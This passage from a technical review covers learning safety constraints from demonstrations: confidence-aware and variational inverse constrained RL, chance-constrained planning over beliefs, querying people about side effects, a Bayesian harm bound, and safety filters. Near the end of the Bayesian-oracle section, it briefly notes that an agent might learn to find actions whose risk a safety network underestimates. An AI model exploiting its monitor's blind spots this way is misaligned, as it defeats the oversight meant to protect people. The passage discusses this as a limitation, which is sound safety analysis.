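The same method can show whether more data are needed. The user chooses a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the algorithm learns a constraint and a policy. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. More demonstrations should help because a small dataset requires a strict constraint, which lowers the reward, and a larger one allows a looser constraint at the same confidence.

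Subramanian and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-legged walker at 80 per cent confidence. As they raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, the number of demonstrations needed grew.

The test measures only reward, so it can detect when a constraint is too restrictive but not when it allows violations. A constraint that wrongly permits a shortcut passes the test if the shortcut yields a high reward.

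The test also assumes that further demonstrations will be informative. In the car example, another thousand trips by the same commuters would leave the 90 per cent quantile at 28.8 metres. In the robot tasks, 20,000 trajectories brought only a small improvement over 300. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead uses samples from the posterior to choose a start and goal for the next demonstration that will reduce the remaining doubt. For the car, this could mean asking for trips in traffic dense enough that a driver would gain from a gap below 30 metres.

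### Confidence is not a violation rate

Saying that a learned constraint is strict enough with probability 0.9 is different from saying that at most 10 per cent of trips violate the true constraint, and neither implies the other. The probability describes the learner's knowledge of the true constraint, not how often trips violate it. If the learner correctly computes 28.8 metres as the 90 per cent quantile for the minimum distance, but the true minimum is 29 metres, a car that always keeps 28.8 metres violates the true constraint on every trip.

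The table shows four possible cases.

| True minimum | Learned minimum | Behaviour of the car | Strict enough? | Trips in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m | 28.8 m | Always keeps 28.8 m | Yes | 0% |
| 29 m | 28.8 m | Always keeps 28.8 m | No | 100% |
| 29 m | 20 m | Goes below 29 m only in dense traffic, on 1 trip in 20 | No | 5% |
| 29 m | 30 m | Follows once per trip, aiming at 30 m with a random error (standard deviation 1 m) | Yes | 16% |

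In the third case the constraint is wrong by 9 metres, but the car seldom gains anything by exploiting the error. In the last case the constraint is strict enough, and the violations come from imprecise control.

Averaging over the posterior connects the two statements. If the posterior is correct and the car obeys the learned constraint exactly, it can violate the true constraint only when the learned one is too loose. Before anyone knows the true minimum, the probability that a given trip violates it is therefore at most 0.1. But the trips do not fail independently. If 1,000 cars all keep 28.8 metres, with probability 0.9 none of them violates the constraint, and with probability 0.1 they all do. An operator who plans to repair about 100 bad cars one by one has therefore misunderstood the risk.

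Subramanian and colleagues define their confidence level as the first statement, but they do not prove that the learned constraint achieves it. They also say they cannot guarantee that the policy will not violate the true constraint.

The method also takes the quantile separately for each trajectory, but "at least as strict as the true constraint" has to hold for all trajectories at once. Suppose a policy can choose among 20 trajectories, and each estimate independently has a 0.9 probability of being cautious enough. The probability that all 20 are cautious enough is then $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. Raising it to 0.9 would require a confidence of about 99.5 per cent for each trajectory. This problem does not arise when the only unknown is a single number, as with the minimum gap, because one quantile then determines the constraint for every trajectory.

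A gap $d$ is safe only if the true minimum gap is at most $d$. The paper's gap example reverses this inequality. It describes a 90 per cent constraint as a gap $d$ such that the true minimum is at least $d$ in 90 per cent of cases. In the car example, that gap would be 19.2 metres, which is too short with probability 0.9.

### What the experiments measured

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method in seven domains and repeated every experiment 50 times. Five domains were simulated robots with a limit on their position and random noise in their movements. The other two used recorded traffic from German highways, with a minimum distance of 20 metres in one and a maximum speed of 40 metres per second in the other. The robots' demonstrations came from artificial experts, as in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The four earlier methods used for comparison also came from that benchmark.

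At 70 per cent confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30 per cent during training for four of the five robots. The exception was a cart balancing a pole, on which every method did badly. The cart earns more reward on the forbidden side. In both highway domains, the method had fewer violations and earned more reward than the earlier methods. Most differences across the seven domains were statistically significant, but some on the cart were not.

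The researchers then varied the confidence level for the walker, using 150 demonstrations. As they raised it from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent, violations and reward fell. The violation rate stayed below one minus the confidence level at every setting. They also compared 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80 per cent confidence. The walker's violation rate ended below 20 per cent each time, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The other robots showed the same pattern, again except for the cart.

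These results support the claim that the confidence setting controls caution. They are much weaker evidence about coverage, the share of learned constraints that are strict enough. Suppose the average violation rate over 50 repeats is 25 per cent. Every policy might violate the constraint on a quarter of its runs, in which case all 50 learned constraints could be too loose. Or a quarter of the policies might always violate it and the rest never do, in which case about three quarters of the constraints could be strict enough. The reported averages do not distinguish between these cases.

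A simulation allows a direct test of coverage, because the true constraint is known. One would repeatedly learn a constraint from fresh demonstrations and count how often it forbids everything that the true constraint forbids. With 50 repeats and a true coverage of 70 per cent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large shortfall. The 50 repeats in the paper differ in their random seeds, but if they use the same demonstrations, they share any error that those demonstrations cause.

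Violations are also easy to limit on the walker. In the noise-free benchmark by Liu and colleagues, methods without a confidence setting violated the walker's constraint in 0 to 19 per cent of runs, so a method can stay below 30 per cent without a correct confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues used a noisier version, which was harder, since the earlier methods did worse on it than theirs.

They also measured calibration, using 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot. A network is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the trajectories it scores at 0.8 are feasible. Their network had a lower calibration error than the variational method on four robots and about the same on the cart. But a network that scored every trajectory at 0.5 would have no calibration error on this balanced set, yet it would be useless as a constraint.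 A small calibration error also does not confirm the confidence level, because a lower bound that works should usually lie below the true frequency rather than match it.

Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70 to 80 per cent gave the best balance between constraint violations and reward. They could judge that balance because they knew the true constraint, but an engineer working with human demonstrations does not know it.

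### Variational ICRL and random dynamics

Variational ICRL (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, also uses Beta distributions, but it fits one to each state-action pair instead of each trajectory. Its training objective has two parts. One rewards constraints that make the demonstrations probable, and the other penalises the fitted distribution $q$ for moving away from a prior chosen in advance:

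$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid D)\,\|\,P(\phi)\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the fitted distribution lies from the prior $P(\phi)$. Liu and colleagues approximate it by adding up a separate term for each state-action pair in the data.

The method takes no confidence level as input. Subramanian and colleagues describe it as returning the mean constraint, while Liu and colleagues say it is cautious because it makes the agent satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution. The second reading would imply a confidence level. If the unknown is a single number and the posterior is correct, the true value and $K$ independent samples are equally likely to be the strictest of the $K+1$ numbers. The strictest sample is therefore at least as strict as the true constraint with probability $K/(K+1)$, which is 0.5 for one sample and 0.9 for nine.

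Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address both randomness in the world and scarce data. To handle the randomness, they apply the budget to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of trips, instead of the expected cost. The earlier policy that costs 10 on one trip in 100 and nothing on the rest meets a budget of 0.1 for expected cost. With $\alpha = 0.25$, its CVaR is 0.4, so it fails the same budget.

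To compensate for the scarce data, they train a second network to generate trajectories resembling those of the experts or the current policy, and add these to the training set. In grid environments, this removed some false constraints near the demonstrated routes. But the generated trajectories contain no new observations of what experts avoid, so they may make the constraint model more certain without adding evidence to justify it. For example, if no driver in the data goes below 30 metres, imitations of those drivers cannot show whether 25 metres is allowed.

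The table gives the percentage of each robot's runs that had a violation. The first two columns of results come from the benchmark, where the robots moved without noise. The next two come from Xu and Liu, who added noise and averaged over four seeds. The last column is the share $\alpha$ that they used for CVaR.

| Robot | Point estimate, no noise | VICRL, no noise | VICRL, noise | Xu and Liu, noise | $\alpha$ |
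|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40 | 0 | 57 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Cart with pole | 73 | 39 | 91 | 52 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 0 | 2 | 37 | 42 | 0.95 |
| Walker | 19 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Swimmer | 88 | 59 | 88 | 86 | 0.95 |

VICRL violated the constraint less often than the maximum-likelihood point estimate on four of the five robots. On the highway, its violation rates were 24 per cent for the speed limit and 31 per cent for the distance, compared with 31 and 41 per cent for the point estimate. These rates are still high for a car, and an engineer could not have predicted them from the method.

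Xu and Liu's method greatly reduced violations for the half-cheetah and the cart, the two robots for which they averaged over the worst quarter of runs. For the other three, they averaged over the worst 95 per cent, which is almost the ordinary mean, and the violation rates hardly differed from VICRL's. This suggests that the stricter risk measure produced much of the improvement, although two robots are too few to be sure. The method also earned more reward than VICRL on all five robots.

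In another experiment, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint. The choice of risk measure still affected how often the agents broke it, and using CVaR led to fewer violations than using the expected cost in most cases. A better estimate of the constraint cannot remove this part of the risk. Their method does not produce a confidence level, and they acknowledge that it lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis.

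These uncertainty-aware methods still need online data, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a confidence level does not cover violations during training.

### When the prior or the model of the experts is wrong

A confidence level depends most on the prior where the demonstrations are least informative. Under the assumptions of the car example, the trips give no evidence about which value between 18 and 30 metres is the true minimum, so the posterior there is the same as the prior. Suppose the engineer had thought short minimums more likely, with a probability density that falls linearly to zero at 30 metres. The 90 per cent quantile would then be 26.2 metres instead of 28.8. If the even spread was the right belief, 26.2 metres is long enough with a probability of 68 per cent, not the stated 90. More trips of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

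Priors described as uninformative have the same problem. For example, giving each cell in a 100-cell grid an independent 50% chance of being forbidden makes it almost certain that between 35 and 65 cells are forbidden. That is a strong assumption to make about a room with one obstacle.

The assumption about how experts behave can also be wrong. Maximum-entropy methods, including VICRL and confidence-aware ICRL, assume that experts are equally likely to choose any of the permitted trajectories with equal reward. Suppose a learner assumes that drivers choose any gap between the true minimum and 60 metres with equal probability. After 20 trips without a gap below 30 metres, a minimum of 30 metres makes the data $(42/30)^{20}\approx840$ times as likely as a minimum of 18 metres does. The 90 per cent quantile for the minimum rises to 29.8 metres. If the drivers kept their distance out of habit,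 the learner has inferred a prohibition from a habit, with high confidence.

Experts who break the rule cause the opposite error. Suppose the true minimum is 28 metres and one reckless driver in the data follows at 22 metres. A learner that treats every demonstration as legal will place the minimum between 18 and 22 metres. If it spreads probability evenly over that range, its 90 per cent quantile is 21.6 metres. This constraint is too loose, but its stated confidence is still 90 per cent. Larger data sets are more likely to include a reckless trip. If one trip in 1,000 is reckless, a set of 1,000 trips contains at least one reckless trip with probability 0.63.

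Liu and colleagues tested this by making artificial experts take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations. The learned policies broke the true constraint more often as that share rose. The maximum-likelihood point estimate was the most robust method, ahead of VICRL, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent. Learning a distribution over constraints gives no protection against such violations, because the likelihood still assumes that the demonstrations are legal. Subramanian and colleagues also assume infallible experts, and name this as a limitation.

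Experts can also obey the rule without doing the task as well as possible. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) assumes that every demonstration satisfies the constraint but may fall short of the best reward by a limited amount. In the earlier example with two roads, experts who may lose up to 10 per cent of the reward could choose the road worth 9 over the road worth 10 even if both were legal, so their detour would no longer prove that the short road is forbidden.

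The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that infer a soft constraint when experts sometimes break the rule. These methods allow the experts a small positive expected cost, so that a single violation does not make the learner treat the behaviour as permitted. The engineer has to choose that allowance without knowing how often the experts violated the constraint, and the trained policy may use the same allowance for its own violations.

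## Planning with a belief over many possible constraints

When only one number is unknown, such as the car's minimum gap, a quantile is enough for planning. An obstacle of unknown size and position has several unknown numbers, and a single estimate of the obstacle does not show how they depend on each other. A planner can instead keep the whole posterior over constraints, called a belief in robotics, and test each candidate plan against it. The probability that a plan is safe is the total probability of the constraints it satisfies.

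Suppose a route passes through ten points near an obstacle, and each point has a 5 per cent probability of being off limits. If all ten depend on the position of the same edge, either all are off limits or none are, and the route's risk is 5 per cent. If they are independent, the risk is $1-0.95^{10}$, about 40 per cent. Each point's probability is the same in both cases, so a planner needs the full belief to tell the cases apart.

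### From demonstrations to a safe plan

Chou and colleagues build such a belief and plan with it in five steps:

1. Extract the set of consistent constraints from the demonstrations, as described earlier.
2. Form the belief by restricting a prior to this set and rescaling it so that it adds up to one.
3. Plan a trajectory that completes the task and is safe with high probability under the belief.
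4. Execute the plan while sensors gather information about the true constraint.
5. Remove every constraint that the sensor readings contradict, rescale the belief, and replan if the current plan now looks unsafe or too costly.

The second step assumes that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal, so the relative probabilities of the remaining constraints depend only on the prior. The main experiments use a uniform prior. In a small test, a prior that assigned higher probability to larger obstacles produced more cautious routes from the same demonstration.

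The third step solves a chance-constrained problem:

$$\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int_{\Theta_\xi} b(\theta)\,d\theta\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

Here $c(\xi)$ is the cost of trajectory $\xi$, $b$ is the belief, $\Theta_\xi$ contains the consistent constraints that the trajectory satisfies, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated risk. A car that keeps a gap of $g$ metres satisfies every minimum up to $g$, so the integral is $(g-18)/12$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the answer is again 28.8 metres, the 90 per cent quantile.

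The two approaches differ once there are two unknown numbers. Suppose a robot passes two obstacles, and each may extend up to 1 metre further than the demonstrations show. All lengths in that range are equally likely, and the two extensions are independent. A route that leaves $x$ extra metres at one obstacle and $y$ at the other is safe with probability $xy$. Using the 90 per cent quantile for each obstacle, which is 0.9 metres, gives a probability of only $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. To reach 0.9, the planner can leave the full metre at one obstacle and 0.9 metres at the other, with the smaller margin where a detour would lengthen the route more.

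For complicated constraints, the integral is too hard to compute exactly. Chou and colleagues therefore have the planner choose both a trajectory and a set of non-overlapping boxes in the space of constraint parameters. The trajectory must satisfy every constraint in the boxes, and the boxes must contain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the belief's probability. In the example with two obstacles, a single box with sides $x$ and $y$ is enough.

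Any solution to this problem provably meets the original chance constraint, though it may not be the optimal plan. The boxes can miss some constraints that the trajectory satisfies, so they can only underestimate its safety. A linear approximation of the volume is faster but loses this guarantee, so the engineer then has to check the probability that the plan is safe.

The theorem's probability is calculated under the belief, and it matches the real probability only if the constraint has the assumed shape, the prior is right, the demonstrators were locally optimal and the model of the dynamics is accurate. The theorem also covers only one plan at a time. If the robot replans after a violation, the new plan adds its own risk, and none of the theorems bounds the total risk.

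The planner can also minimise $\varepsilon$, which gives the safest plan available, or minimise the ratio of cost to safety probability. If a robot can keep trying, and each attempt succeeds independently, this ratio is the expected cost of reaching the goal. For example, if each attempt costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5, the expected cost is 20. The ratio includes the effort wasted on failed attempts but not the harm they may do.

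### Sampling from the belief

The box method needs simple dynamics and a prior that is easy to integrate over boxes. Otherwise, Chou and colleagues sample constraints from the belief, usually 100 of them. One of their planners searches for the route that violates the fewest sampled constraints. Another works on a network of possible movements, estimates from the samples how likely each movement is to be safe, and penalises the risky ones.

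Sampling removes the guarantee, because a plan may satisfy all the sampled constraints and still violate many others. A given plan with a 5 per cent risk of violation passes 100 random samples with probability $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006. But a planner searches among many plans, and if there are 20 that each fail under a different 5 per cent of the constraints, the probability that at least one passes every sample is about 0.11. The same selection effect leads an optimiser to choose plans whose costs are underestimated.

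The network planner also overestimates the risk of a route along a single uncertain edge, as in the example with ten points. It adds up the logarithms of the safety probabilities, which amounts to treating the movements as independent.

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, rather than with samples or boxes. Some shapes, such as a tree, would need too many boxes. The method uses the demonstrations' optimality conditions to find where the constraint restricts a trajectory and in which direction it tightens there, then fits the Gaussian process to these findings. The planner can then compute exactly how likely a trajectory is to be safe under the fitted model, although this probability is again accurate only to the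 extent that the model is.

### Learning while the robot moves

New information during the task can greatly narrow the belief. If the car tries a gap of 25 metres and finds it long enough, the true minimum must lie between 18 and 25 metres, and the 90 per cent quantile falls to 24.3 metres. If the car finds that 25 metres is too short, the range becomes 25 to 30 metres and the quantile rises to 29.5 metres.

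The car would have difficulty learning this. A robot arm with a contact sensor detects when it touches a shelf, but a car may detect that its gap was too short only when it fails to stop in time. Learning by touching an obstacle assumes that one violation is tolerable. It may be tolerable for a slow arm and a sturdy shelf, but not for a car or for a treatment policy that tests the limit of a safe dose.

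When the constraint is a visible obstacle, a sensor that works at a distance avoids this problem and also makes the update faster. A laser scan shows whether each point is free or occupied, and Chou and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to process 30,000 such points. A contact shows only that some point on the arm touched something, so the algorithm has to consider many combinations. Processing one contact with 300 candidate points took 30 minutes.

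The robot can compute some of its responses in advance. If there are no obstacles outside the model, the robot may have to change its plan only where the plan enters possibly unsafe space, so there are few cases to prepare for.

### Three experiments

Chou and colleagues compared their planner with several alternatives on three simulated tasks. The table shows averages for the two quadrotor tasks, and lower figures are always better.

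| Task | Measure | Belief planner | Alternative | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a load | Violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (sampled constraints) | 9.10 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (guaranteed-safe) | 5.51 |
| Arm near a shelf | Joint movement, radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations) | 143.31 |

The loaded quadrotor from the earlier example, with its uncertain thrust limit and obstacle, had 30 time steps to reach the goal from a lower starting point. No trajectory could do this while satisfying every consistent constraint. The belief planner planned a path over all the possible obstacles that risked exceeding the thrust limit. The sampling planner added random constraints until the problem had no solution, then used its last feasible plan. The optimistic planner avoided only the space that every consistent constraint forbids, plus a small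 margin.

The belief planner's first plan was safe under only 69 per cent of the belief, so about three flights in ten had at least one violation. The replacement plans made after one, two, three and four violations were safe with probabilities of 55, 56, 74 and 98 per cent under the updated beliefs. These figures imply an average of 0.53 violations per flight, close to the measured 0.54. Chou and colleagues also found that the distribution of violations over 500,000 simulated flights matched the predicted one.

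The match confirms that the planner computes its probabilities correctly. It is not evidence that the belief is right, because the simulation drew the "true" constraints from the same belief, as did the maze experiment. In a real building where large obstacles are more common than the uniform prior implies, the quadrotor could violate constraints much more often.

In the maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but left their sizes uncertain. The quadrotor could see obstacles within 2 metres, and the planner required it to be able to brake before entering any space that might be blocked. Provided the simplified model of its motion was accurate, it therefore never collided and risked only having to take a detour.

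The comparison with the guaranteed-safe planner is especially useful because neither planner accepted collisions. The guaranteed-safe planner used almost five times as much control effort because it avoided every possible obstacle from the start, while the belief planner tried a probable opening and had another route ready. The belief planner used less effort by checking the opening before committing to a route, which works only if the sensors can detect the constraint in time.

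Given two demonstrations, the arm had to move from below a shelf to above it. It hit the unmodelled obstacle described earlier, then finished without another collision. The belief planner needed 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 for the alternative without demonstrations. That alternative also lacked the assumption that obstacles are boxes, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole difference. The optimistic planner did much worse because it learned nothing about neighbouring movements when one failed. With imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the belief planner needed 7.78 radians.

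### Four ways to judge the same plan

Engineers with the same belief can choose different plans if they use different decision rules. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse where part of the floor is off limits. The true constraint is X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows how many metres of forbidden floor each route would cross under each constraint.

| Route | Time | X | Y | Z | Probability of a violation | Expected metres | CVaR, worst 20% |
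|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | 30 min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Shortcut | 10 min | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Here the conditional value at risk (CVaR) covers the worst 20 per cent of the belief, not of trips. For the corridor, half of that share is constraint Z, with 10 metres, and the other half has no violation, so the average is 5. The engineer picks the fastest route that meets the chosen limit:

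- A worst-case rule requires zero metres under every possible constraint and selects the perimeter.
- A chance constraint with $\varepsilon=0.1$ selects the corridor.
- A limit of 0.5 on the expected metres selects the shortcut.
- A limit of 0.5 on the CVaR selects the perimeter. If the average covered the worst 80 per cent of the belief instead, the shortcut would also qualify, with a CVaR of exactly 0.5, and it is faster.

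The ratio of cost to safety probability is 30 for the perimeter, 22.2 for the corridor and 16.7 for the shortcut, so a planner that minimises this ratio also takes the shortcut.

The chance constraint counts the corridor's 10 metres under Z as one violation, no worse than a single metre. This makes sense if stepping onto the forbidden floor is equally bad whatever the distance travelled on it. If the damage grows with distance and is repairable, the expected number of metres is a better measure. CVaR is useful when a small chance of serious damage should weigh heavily.

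The worst-case rule doesn't use the probabilities, so the engineer can get them wrong without making the robot unsafe. But even a very improbable constraint can force a long detour or leave no plan, as it would have for the loaded quadrotor. The chance constraint is sensitive to small errors near its limit. If the probability of Z rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the corridor would no longer qualify and the robot would need ten more minutes. None of these rules protects against a true constraint that is missing from the belief.

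### Asking a person

If someone can tell the robot which constraint is true, it can take the fastest safe route: the shortcut under X, the corridor under Y and the perimeter under Z. The average time is 15 minutes, without any violations. Waiting for an answer is therefore better than always following the perimeter if the wait is less than 15 minutes.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study which questions a robot should ask a person. Their robot has to turn off a switch. It knows that it may change some features, such as its own location, but not whether it may dirty a carpet, move a box or leave a door open. Until a person gives permission, it follows the best policy that leaves these uncertain features unchanged.

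The robot first works out which questions could matter. The quickest route crosses the carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and sometimes moving one of two boxes. Questions about a third box and another door are irrelevant because the robot would not want to change either, whatever the answers were.

It then asks a single question about a fixed number of features, chosen to minimise its maximum regret. Regret is how much better the result would have been after the best alternative question. Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature. Crossing the carpet would save 6 minutes, and moving a box would save 4. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but the box is free, with a regret of 4. If it asks about the box, the regret can be 6, so it asks about the carpet.

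This choice does not depend on probabilities. If the person would allow the carpet with probability 0.05 and the box with probability 0.9, asking about the box would save 3.6 minutes on average, and asking about the carpet would save only 0.3. A robot with a good belief could use it to make this choice, and a mistake in that belief would only waste time.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares minimax regret with maximising worst-case value as ways to choose a policy when rewards are uncertain. The minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret but took much longer to compute. Comparing true regret somewhat favours these policies, since they are chosen to minimise maximum regret.

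In 1,500 simulated trials with ten randomly placed carpets, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case they could check. A greedy method that needed less computation did almost as well when the robot could ask about very few features, and even random questions worked when it could ask about nearly all of them. Choosing questions carefully helped most when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only some of them.

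Sometimes the robot has no safe policy to start with. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let it ask one question at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and the other two with probability 0.6 each. If the robot asks about feature 1 first, a "no" rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with feature 2 because a "yes" is more likely, it needs 2.24.

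Finding the best sequence of questions takes too long when there are many features. As an approximation, the robot asks about the feature expected to bring it closest to proving either that a safe route exists or that none does. A safe route exists if every combination of features that could block all the routes includes at least one free feature. No safe route exists if every route includes at least one locked feature. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, the approximation took nearly as few questions as the best sequence. With 14 carpets, computing the best sequence took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than the approximation.

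An approximation in this method can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot uses the approximate calculations only to choose what to ask, and its final policy still leaves every unapproved feature unchanged. By contrast, an error in the probabilities used in a chance-constrained plan can directly cause a violation.

The safety of this approach depends on people's answers and on the list of features. The method assumes that people answer correctly, but drivers may not know whether a 25-metre gap is long enough. It also assumes that an answer about one feature gives no information about the others, so the robot may ask separately about ten boxes that all follow the same rule. Most seriously, the robot can't ask about a side effect that its model omits. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't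 include this effect. The article's remedies are to learn from users' feedback and to change the environment to make the harm less likely.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A person isn't always available to answer questions, and a robot may have to decide about each action as it comes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how the world works gives it a high probability of causing harm.

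Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm under the first two and a 90 per cent chance under the third. The weighted average is 9.9 per cent, so a system that blocks actions above 10 per cent would allow this one, even though it will probably cause harm if the third hypothesis is true.

Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses they keep. With $\alpha=0.05$, they would keep the third hypothesis in the example, and the bound would be 90 per cent. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 would exclude that hypothesis and lower the bound to 1 per cent.

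Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The proof has three steps:

1. The true hypothesis generates the data, so the reciprocal of its posterior probability never increases on average.
2. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is therefore at most $\delta$.
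3. Otherwise its posterior probability always stays above $\alpha$. The combined probability of any group of hypotheses is at most one, so the method always keeps the true hypothesis, and the maximum is at least as high as the true value.

This works even when the agent's own actions determine which data it sees. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require choosing $\alpha$. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

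The guarantee with $\alpha$ requires exact posteriors and a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a positive prior probability. It also requires $\alpha$ to be small enough for that prior probability, which is unknown because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1 in 20,000 can block an action.

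In the car example, every value of the minimum gap has zero prior probability, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Suppose we allow only the 13 whole numbers of metres from 18 to 30 and assume that the true minimum is one of them. The demonstrations leave all 13 equally likely, and any $\alpha$ small enough for the theorem keeps them all. The strictest hypothesis requires 30 metres, so the bound blocks every shorter gap. The gaps it still allows are exactly the guaranteed-safe set. The cautious bound improves on that set only when data have made some strict hypotheses very improbable.

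Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten actions, whose rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary numbers. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the method blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to one, where the method blocked few actions. At intermediate values it did about as well as a system that averaged over the hypotheses.

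Risk accumulates over a game, so a limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total. Even a system that knew the true probabilities had many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Taking 25 actions at that limit leads to an explosion with probability $1-0.9^{25}\approx0.93$. Keeping the total risk over those 25 actions below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent per action.

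The overall share of cases in which the bound holds can also be misleading. For large $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, but it was usually too low for actions with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion. The high overall share came from less dangerous actions, whose risk was easier to overestimate.

Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as an open problem. A simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action that the agent has never tried. Blocking the action prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. They suggest that a mentor could safely supply that evidence by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

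In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors and search for the most cautious plausible hypothesis. The theorem doesn't cover the network's errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

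## Safety filters built on a learned constraint

A safety filter for a moving system must replace any dangerous action it blocks. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, for example, has to do something in the next half second. The replacement comes from a backup policy, such as one that brakes as hard as possible.

### How a filter decides

At every step, the filter works as follows:

1. The task policy, which pursues the reward, proposes an action.
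2. The filter predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. It predicts whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, it passes the proposed action. If not, the backup acts instead.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and chooses an action every half second. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. When the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, the task policy proposes holding the speed. That would leave 30 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter passes the action. At 30 metres, the policy proposes the same action. That would leave only 20 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

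*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids the failure set for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the filter identifies these states perfectly, the system stays recoverable forever. Every action the filter passes leads to another recoverable state. When the filter refuses an action, the backup takes the first step of a plan that ends safely, and the rest of that plan is still available at the next step.

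The argument requires the constraint, the dynamics and the backup to be right. In the car example, an error in any one of them is enough to cause harm:

- The true rule is to stay 10 metres from the obstacle, but the learned constraint requires only 3. The filter works exactly as designed, and the car stops 5 metres away, which violates the true rule.
- The road is wet, and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared. The filter still assumes 8, so it lets the car hold its speed until 30 metres. The car now needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.
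- The brakes respond half a second late. The car covers 10 of the last 30 metres at full speed and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

Engineers can measure braking distances on a test track, and Mootz and colleagues checked their backup in 2,500 simulated runs. Engineers can check a learned constraint this way only if someone can tell them which outcomes break the true rule.

### Where the learned constraint enters

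The learned constraint defines what counts as failure in the third step. Many filters do not simulate the backup each time but compute a safety value in advance, using a method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state, and the margin $\ell(s)$ is positive in states the constraint allows and negative in states it forbids. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it always takes the safest action. A negative $V(s)$ means the system can no longer avoid a forbidden state. The backup is the action whose next state has the highest $V$. If the learned constraint omits an obstacle, $V$ can be too high at every distance and speed from which the car can no longer avoid the obstacle.

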